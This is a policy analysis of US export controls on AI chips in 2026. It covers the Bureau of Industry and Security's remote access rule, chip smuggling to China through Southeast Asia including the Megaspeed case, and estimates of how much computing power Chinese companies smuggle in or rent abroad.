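| | H100 or H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Most chips a data center can provide without passing the threshold | 757 | 333 |
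| In complete units | 94 servers of 8 chips | 4 racks of 72 chips |
| Share of a site with 100,000 such chips | 0.76% | 0.33% |

WilmerHale noted that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than twice this amount each year without a license. A Chinese tenant using 757 H100s, just under the threshold, at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Biden administration wanted to control model weights. So the allowance is of little use for training the most advanced models, but it is enough to adapt an existing model or run one for a sizable business.

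The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule is unclear about whether the 12 million threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, while others refer to power for "companies". Katten describes the threshold as the amount supplied to a single company, while WilmerHale's account suggests adding up what all the Chinese companies at a site receive.

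The difference could decide whether a data center needs a license. If 20 Chinese companies each rent 100 B200s at the same site, each has 3.6 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 72 million, six times the threshold. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will count the companies' combined TPP.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and the link can be digital. This matters most for training, because chips working on the same model must constantly exchange data. A company that only wants to run finished models could rent 300 B200s at each of ten unconnected sites and split its users among them. If BIS treats those sites as unlinked, the company would have 3,000 B200s without any site passing the threshold.

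The rule also covers data center customers that serve Chinese companies. If a startup in Singapore rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Shenzhen, the computing power it rents can count toward the threshold. According to Holland & Knight, the same applies if the startup supplies models to the Shenzhen company. The standard is broad because many software companies outside China sell AI services to Chinese businesses.

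### What suppliers and data centers have to find out

A supplier needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

BIS expects suppliers to get and keep records of the data center's checks on its customers. The checks must cover whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight and Katten say that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Under either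 reading, a data center that keeps its customer list secret will have trouble buying chips.

These ownership questions go further than the headquarters test. A cloud customer with its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company would ordinarily pass that test even if a Chinese investor held 30 percent of its shares, but the supplier must still find out about the investor. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be widening the idea of an "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, which would make the investor's voting rights and board seats important too.

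Suppliers must tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if, after delivery, it starts providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. The data center's owner or operator must then apply for that permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a license for particular items or destinations.

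Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule just by building the chips into their own products. The EAR's "de minimis" provisions generally exempt a foreign-made product from US rules if its share of controlled American content is small enough. BIS removed this exemption for anyone who knows that a product containing the chips will end up in a use the rule restricts.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

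Data centers that already served Chinese companies on a large scale must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) noted that BIS did not explain how it would treat an operator that applies in December and is still waiting for an answer in late February.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. It said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese retail and video companies with customers around the world, which need a lot of computing power for recommendations.

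The exemption is narrow, however. The data center may provide the computing power only for the exempt use, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The definition of that use excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese video company could use exempt chips to rank clips but not to run a chatbot or write captions, and someone would have to verify that it used them only for exempt work. A chip can switch from ranking clips to training a language model in minutes, and an inspector looking at the server would see no difference.

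### The five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a license for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use it. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

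Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States do not need this license for their own data centers in the five countries. In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the model and number of chips, their TPP, the date, the destination, the companies involved and their ultimate parents. These reports could give BIS its first regular record of American companies' chips in Southeast Asia, but they cover only deliveries and would not show whether a server was later moved out of the data center.

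BIS also said it would monitor countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also blacklist foreign companies or temporarily bar exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt even exporters that have nothing to do with chips, such as those selling furniture or palm oil.

The rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. BIS deleted the country tiers, the control on model weights, the exception for small orders and the program for preapproved data centers, according to the National Law Review. A Malaysian company may need a license to let a Chinese customer train a model on its servers, even though the export control specific to the weights of the most advanced models no longer exists.

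The remaining provisions concern chips that foreign companies design for themselves. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-center chips, and BIS made that presumption harder to overcome if the designer is based in China, any of the five countries, or various other places. Designers headquartered in some places, including Israel, can no longer rely on "authorized" status and need BIS's specific approval. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for designers that did not already have that approval.

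### Three data centers under the rule

**A US hyperscaler in Malaysia with a large Chinese tenant.** Suppose an American company has 20,000 B200s near Kuala Lumpur and rents 5,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Because the company is American, its supplier can ship more chips to Malaysia without the new country license, as long as the supplier files the monthly reports. But BIS didn't exempt American-run data centers from the remote access requirement. The 5,000 rented chips have a combined TPP of 180 million, 15 times the threshold, so the company needs a license by February 17 to keep serving the tenant.

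Without a license, the hyperscaler could cut the tenant to 333 chips or end the contract. Moving the tenant to its data center in Ireland would not help, because the requirement applies in every foreign country. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it seems not to cover chips that never left the United States. If so, a data center in Virginia could rent the same tenant 5,000 B200s without this license, which is hard to reconcile with a policy based on who uses the chips.

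The tenant's share of the site matters too. BIS now claims that exporters already needed a license under the 2023 rule if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, which it defines as using more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power. A tenant renting 5,000 of the 20,000 chips is well below that threshold. If it rented 11,000, the hyperscaler and its suppliers might have to report themselves for a past violation. They might also face a tougher review in future, because BIS normally presumes denial when it regards chips as exported for a Chinese company.

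Suppose a Malaysian operator with no Chinese tenants orders 1,000 B200s to serve local banks and universities. It needs a license for the whole order. The licensing decision depends partly on Malaysia's export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement, which the company can do little about.

The Malaysian company must also satisfy its supplier that no Chinese company is renting above the threshold, directly or through someone else. An American competitor in Malaysia needs only a monthly report to import the same chips. BIS is in effect using the operator's nationality to judge whether the chips are likely to be smuggled elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to fight smuggling if American companies are more careful, but it has little to do with who uses the chips. The Malaysian company might do better to lease its building to an American hyperscaler, because BIS exempts chips for an American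 end user.

Abu Dhabi's G42 is exempt from import licenses, but that exemption does not override the remote access rule, according to Legal 500. G42 therefore needs a license, like anyone else, to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP. That threshold is a little under 1 percent of the total performance of the 35,000 Blackwell chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025.

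The rule restores part of what, according to Just Security, Washington gave up in July, when G42 stopped needing licenses to which BIS could attach security conditions. It still doesn't limit how many chips G42 may import for Emirati or American customers. BIS has asked G42 to become a US company, but the remote access requirement would still apply if it did.

| | Needs a license to import chips? | Needs a license to serve Chinese companies above the threshold? |
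|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler in Malaysia | No, if its supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Malaysian operator | Yes, with case-by-case review | Yes |
| G42 in Abu Dhabi | No, until April 2027, if all end users are on the approved list | Yes |
| Unlisted Emirati company | Yes, with a presumption of approval | Yes |

### Whether BIS has the authority

Critics say BIS is regulating a service that Congress never put under its control. WilmerHale described the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under the 2018 law, because BIS would control what foreign companies do with computing capacity in addition to chip exports. BIS's campaign for the Remote Access Security Act supports the critics, since the bureau would have had less reason to seek the law if it already had the power to restrict renting.

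BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency has long required licenses for exporting otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knows they are for a dangerous use, such as making chemical weapons. On this reasoning, BIS is still regulating the chip, and renting it to a Chinese company is one of the uses for which the exporter needs a license.

This argument is strongest for new shipments, because there is an export and the supplier knows what the chips are for. It is weaker for chips already in Malaysia, because BIS has to treat a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". The EAR's definition of a transfer includes changes of use, so BIS has some basis for this.

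The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. A data center that has rented to the same Chinese tenant since 2024 has not shipped anything or changed how it uses its chips since the rule appeared. WilmerHale found that BIS had not identified which prohibition the operator would violate by continuing. That may be why BIS threatened future export restrictions instead of fines. The threat gives a foreign data center that plans to buy more American chips good reason to meet the deadline, whether or not a court would uphold it.

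Lawyers object even more to BIS applying its reading to past exports. The bureau maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that rented most of a data center, and it told companies that had violated the rule to disclose the violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster called its claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The National Law Review mocked BIS for making a ban on renting retroactive, but this overstates the bureau's claim, which covered only cases where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. Even so, companies that had relied on the bureau's published advice about cloud services had little warning that it read the 2023 rule this way.

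Congress could settle the question for future rentals by passing the AI OVERWATCH Act's provisions against remote access. The final wording would determine whether those provisions support every part of BIS's rule.

### Burden, discretion and a divided government

The rule requires paperwork from far more companies than those with Chinese customers. A server manufacturer selling to a data center in Norway must now ask who owns the data center's customers, and the data center must ask its customers whom they serve. Katten warned that lenders should also take notice, since a data center that loses its main tenant may be unable to repay its debts. Large American cloud companies already have departments for this work, but most smaller operators in Jakarta or São Paulo do not, so the rule could push business toward the large American companies.

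Supporters can reply that building abroad without national caps requires checks of this kind. BIS cannot inspect every data center, but suppliers can refuse to sell to operators that won't answer questions. Without the presumption against operators that don't answer, one with something to hide could avoid scrutiny by saying nothing. The method works less well against a tenant that lies. A Chinese company that rents through a Singapore shell company with local directors will appear in the records as a Singaporean customer, and even a conscientious supplier may approve it.

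There is also an argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips openly. An American provider can see roughly how much computing power a tenant uses, so if the rule drives Chinese developers from rented chips to smuggled ones, Washington will know less about how much they use. Case-by-case review lets BIS license selected tenants with conditions, which could prevent some of this loss.

That discretion worries companies because BIS named three factors it will consider for the five countries, but none for data centers serving Chinese companies. Legal 500 took "case-by-case" to mean that BIS would be open to issuing licenses, but the phrase is also consistent with denying every application. A hyperscaler signing a ten-year lease on a building cannot tell whether it will be allowed to serve its largest tenant in March.

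The undefined standard should trouble the policy's supporters as much as it troubles the companies, because the Trump administration could refuse all large Chinese tenants this winter and approve them next summer as part of a trade deal, without changing the regulation. BIS also set a more lenient standard for renting than for selling. A Chinese developer that wants 5,000 Blackwells for its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, while a hyperscaler that wants to rent that developer the same number gets a case-by-case review. A rental can be canceled, which partly justifies the difference, but the difference fits poorly with the claim that what matters is who uses the chips.

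Disagreement inside the government makes the outcome harder to predict. In its announcement, BIS wrote that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

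Who wrote the rule matters for how it is carried out, though it does not by itself make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own name and procedures. BIS's staff will have to answer companies' questions, decide on licenses and pursue violators under a text that the bureau has publicly said others wrote. If BIS's leaders disagree with the rule, they can weaken it considerably by granting licenses generously or enforcing it slowly. The White House could also keep control of individual decisions, as it did with much of the Gulf policy.

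### First reactions

Industry lawyers responded within days, and much of their advice concerned how companies could limit the rule's effect on them. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies with several data centers work out whether BIS would treat the sites as linked, and consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identified the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up sites as the main points for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule is already in force, so any changes would come after companies have begun to comply.

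The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use helps check the reported chip count, because a data center that reports 10,000 B200s but draws only enough electricity for 6,000 would need to explain the difference. The disclosures could help Malaysian operators get licenses, since BIS considers a country's export controls and cooperation, but they would not reveal who rents the chips.

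Besides threatening countermeasures, Beijing can use the talks over the trade truce to ask for lenient treatment of Chinese tenants. The truce expires more than five weeks before existing data centers need their licenses, and many applications may still be pending when it does.

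## Do chips sent to third countries reach China?

Some chips sent to third countries do reach China. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". People now disagree about how many chips reach China this way and whether the very large campuses planned for the Gulf would increase that number.

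### How smugglers obtain chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two main smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in several countries and ship them to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company outside China that buys servers in bulk from manufacturers, runs some of them and sends the rest to China. Chinese sellers told reporters they used simple tricks to avoid detection, such as labeling shipments as tea or toys.

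Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

BIS gave sellers its list of 11 warning signs in May 2025. One is a data center operator that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it ordered. Checking for this should expose a shell company with a rented office, but not a cloud company that runs most of the chips it buys and diverts the rest.

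### How many chips

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Matching the smuggled chips would take about 290,000 B200s, which would draw about 0.6 gigawatts.

The table compares this with two earlier estimates. The ChinaTalk figure combines CNAS's estimate for 2024 with a projection for 2025 by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria.

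| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its figure. For the first, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The result was 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which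 gave 700,000.

The assumption about how much smuggling is detected matters most and has the least evidence to support it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If the rate is near 80 percent, investigators already know about most of the smuggling, but if it is near 10 percent, the cases described below are a small part of it.

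The allegations are also concentrated in two cases. Supermicro, a US server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversions, or 89 percent. Prosecutors have charged people in the Supermicro case but nobody in the Megaspeed case. If Megaspeed still has all its chips, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows for this by estimating that Megaspeed diverted between zero and 50,000 chips.

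The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because two of them rely partly on the third. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled the Chinese resale market largely on CNAS's work, so an error in CNAS's view of that market would affect all three. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range is several times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country.

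Smuggling also grew quickly. Epoch AI's central estimate rises from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but their total computing power triples, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. One cause was probably the US ban on the H20 between April and July 2025, which left Chinese companies without a legal alternative. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in those months.

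For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, drew on Chinese procurement contracts from after that ban, dated July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It concluded that China was still obtaining restricted chips through illicit channels, opaque networks of vendors and resale in third countries.

None of these sources gives the share of chips shipped to a host country that later goes to China, which is the figure that would best answer the question. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. The share for Southeast Asia is probably well above that, because most known smuggling routes run through the region even though most of the world's chips go elsewhere.

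### What prosecutors have charged and proved

The largest US case began in March 2026 with the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse him and two colleagues of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly sent the servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, and used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers had no room to store or use so many. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest went there too.

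| Case | Alleged or admitted amount | Route or method | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Charges |
| Three people arrested in late March 2026 | 750 servers, about $170 million | False statements that the servers were not for China | Charges |
| Three men in Singapore | Servers worth $390 million | Allegedly false statements to suppliers | Charges in Singapore |
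| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Diversion to China | Plea deal |

In Florida, the Department of Justice also charged four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, over exports of Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) reported 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. It did not say how many had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial.

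Only one figure in Epoch AI's list, Hao Global's 1,776 chips, is marked as coming from a plea deal, and it amounts to about 0.3 percent of Epoch's central estimate. Courts have therefore confirmed that smuggling happens but have tested hardly any of the numbers. An indictment is still better evidence than a dealer's claim to a reporter, because prosecutors expect to have to prove their allegations.

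Penalties are a poor guide to the scale of chip smuggling. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the 12 months to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But more than four-fifths of that total came from two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. $252 million came from Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment, and $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems over chip design technology.

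### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In November 2023, an entity belonging to Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive, sold the company to a Singaporean owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*. Much of its business was renting computing power to the Chinese company Alibaba, a practice US rules had allowed.

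US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Bloomberg's trade records indicated that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. After Bloomberg asked about the missing 50,000, Nvidia visited separate warehouses and found circuit boards with Blackwell chips, but an Nvidia official would not say how many.

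A cloud company may have legitimate reasons to store chips, such as waiting for a building or a power connection. But these chips had arrived more than six months earlier, and few companies would choose to leave such expensive equipment idle for that long. Bloomberg has also reported, based on filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a data center in Shanghai. If that is right, it is stronger evidence than the gap in the count, because it would show that chips reached China.

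Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed without charging it. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. On June 24 BIS agents inspected Megaspeed, and Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offense by Huang over the declarations. They gave her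 a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

Singapore blames the American side for part of the difficulty. Its police sought information from Supermicro, which supplied servers relevant to the investigation. The ministry says that the company cooperated little and that US authorities gave limited help despite repeated requests. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation in Singapore.

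Nvidia's conduct makes its assurances hard to rely on. In June 2025 it put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list after a visit to the company. Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look in some of the boxes during that visit. In October Nvidia said publicly that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, and did not mention the list. The next month a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia imported another 17,544 Blackwell chips through a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated in testimony that Nvidia might not have told such partners that it had blocked sales to Megaspeed.

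### The resignation at Nvidia and the Entity List

Some chips sent to third countries may reach China, but the extent is disputed. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Chinese companies can also use chips remotely by renting computing power from data centers abroad, so they can benefit from the chips without importing them.

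The affair is relevant to smuggling because Nvidia's inspections had been the main public assurance that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. Jensen Huang had not told his board or the government about the relationship, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He still says Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed but is investigating.

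Hours after his return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Suppliers need a license to sell US-controlled goods to a listed company, and BIS rejects applications by default. One of the six was a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

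Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US trade representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall, *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026). Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry. Diplomacy may also have contributed to the delay. Reuters reported in June, during the trade truce with China, that Washington was holding off on listing Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

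Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that listing Megaspeed would do little because BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS rejected this reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument on advanced chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* pointed out. The omission could still matter for weaker chips that the rule doesn't cover.

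The listing's timing limits its value more than the missing footnote does. Megaspeed had already imported its chips, and Malaysian companies have already needed a license for new ones since November 19. The listing may have more effect by prompting other governments to act. Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

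### Are very large campuses harder to smuggle from?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argue that nobody can remove chips from a closely watched campus unnoticed. David Sacks has remarked that inspectors can easily count two-ton server racks, which is fair once the racks are running. A gigawatt of B200s fills about 7,000 racks of 72 chips, and a small team with the shipping records could check them all. The operator would also notice a missing rack because it would lose the income from it.

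In the known cases, chips were mostly diverted before anyone installed them. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly passed servers on to brokers without running them. At Megaspeed, the doubts concern chips in boxes and warehouses. An inspector's count of chips proves little unless the inspector knows how many arrived, where all of the owner's buildings are, and whether the racks contain real processors.

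Chips are harder to divert on their way to a campus with a few large operators, because they can go straight from the server maker to one known address. Each reseller gives smugglers another chance, and Jensen Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". But diverting even 1% of the chips at a one-gigawatt campus would mean a loss of 5,000 B200s, equivalent to more than 11,000 H100s. Only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases on Epoch AI's list of diversions are larger.

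There is much stronger evidence of chips reaching China through Southeast Asia than through the Gulf. Prosecutors and journalists repeatedly describe routes through Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, and none of the cases above involves a data center in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The UAE also has its own export controls and a resident BIS officer. Singapore investigates false declarations made on its territory but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

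But the Gulf's clean record has hardly been tested. Its buyers have needed US licenses since 2023, and G42 reportedly received its first large order only in May 2026, after the period that Epoch AI studied. Malaysia could import chips without a license for almost all of that period. The difference between the two records may therefore reflect how many chips each place received, and under what rules, more than how honest or careful their companies are. The Gulf also built its record under a license requirement that has not applied to G42 since July 2026.

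### Inspections and location checks

BIS can inspect chips after delivery, as it did at Megaspeed, but that inspection was voluntary and did not establish where the chips had gone. The bureau also has little money for enforcement. CNAS put its annual export enforcement budget at about $55 million, while smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $313 million for BIS as a whole, up from $191 million, and CNAS urged Congress to grant it. CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty. This could expose schemes that inspectors would miss, because someone inside the company has to falsify the paperwork.

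Location verification would let BIS check chips without sending anyone. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken puts a limit on the distance:

**Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out China. Real networks are slower than light, so a chip that is really in Malaysia may need several servers nearby to pass this test. A chip in China cannot pass by forwarding the signal, since that only adds time. It could pass if someone extracted the secret that identifies it and used it to answer from Malaysia.

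The check proves only where a chip is, and only while it is switched on. A chip stored in a warehouse is off and can't respond, so BIS would need a rule for chips that stop responding. Under such a rule, Megaspeed would have had to explain its stored boards within weeks.

CNAS suggested making regular location checks a condition of export licenses. That condition would no longer apply to G42 or the American companies on the UAE's approved list. The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act, which has bipartisan support, could cover them if Congress passes the pending defense package.

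In 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals for backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips, arguing that they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against a switch that could disable a hospital's servers, but a much weaker one against a location check, which gives nobody control of the chip. Foreign customers may still dislike hardware that reports its location to the US government, and China could cite location checks as another reason to keep Nvidia's products out.

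Nvidia has since moved some way toward the idea. Huang said in his written statement to the Senate committee that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, and had created the positions of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. The Megaspeed case gives Congress good reason to want a check that does not depend on the seller's own assurances.

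## How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Researchers' central estimates put the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026 at around one million H100-equivalents, between a fifth and a little over a third of all the AI computing power available to them. Supplying that much would take about 440,000 B200s, which would draw nearly 0.9 gigawatts. The rented total is larger than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips, because rented chips stay where the exporter sent them.

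### What the estimates count

The most quoted figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants tighter controls. It estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Business Standard reported from Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article based on the South China Morning Post's reporting, gives the underlying numbers. IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign clouds. It estimated a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million by remote access, and forecast 8.8 million for the end of 2027, including 2.8 million by remote access.

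Those figures work out to 22 and 32 percent, so the press rounded both shares up slightly. Neither news report explains how IFP measured rented computing power, which is the hardest part to observe. IFP also called for tighter limits on cloud access, so its 2027 forecast presumably describes what would happen if renting continued as before.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, gives a median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Aqib Zakaria started with clusters that Chinese companies were known to use abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses with Oracle. He added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, drawn from tender documents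 and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A simulation then repeatedly picked random values from all these ranges and totaled them to produce the distribution from which he took the median.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) set upper and lower limits on the amount. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for leading US developers. That left about 9 million that anyone could in principle rent. Her lower limit, 670,000, is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. She thought the true figure was probably near the lower limit, if the reports were accurate.

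| Estimate | Rented, H100-equivalents | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million | 36% |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| IFP, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million, implied | About 20% |
| IFP forecast, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

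The estimates agree more closely on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad than on its share of China's total. The share is lower in later estimates mainly because they assume that China has far more computing power from other sources. The agreement on the amount is only modest evidence that it is correct, since King and ChinaTalk both used the same press reports of large deals.

ChinaTalk's April and November estimates are also hard to reconcile. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Yet ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals rose by only 170,000 between April and November. Some of the new capacity came online before April, but the gap suggests that the April estimate was too high or the November estimate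 is too low.

Electricity use provides a rough check on these estimates. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That implies about 2 gigawatts at the time of the forecast. At 2 kilowatts per B200, this could power about a million B200s, equivalent to over 2 million H100s. Older chips do less work per watt, so the forecast doesn't contradict the lower estimates, but it doesn't suggest they are too high either.

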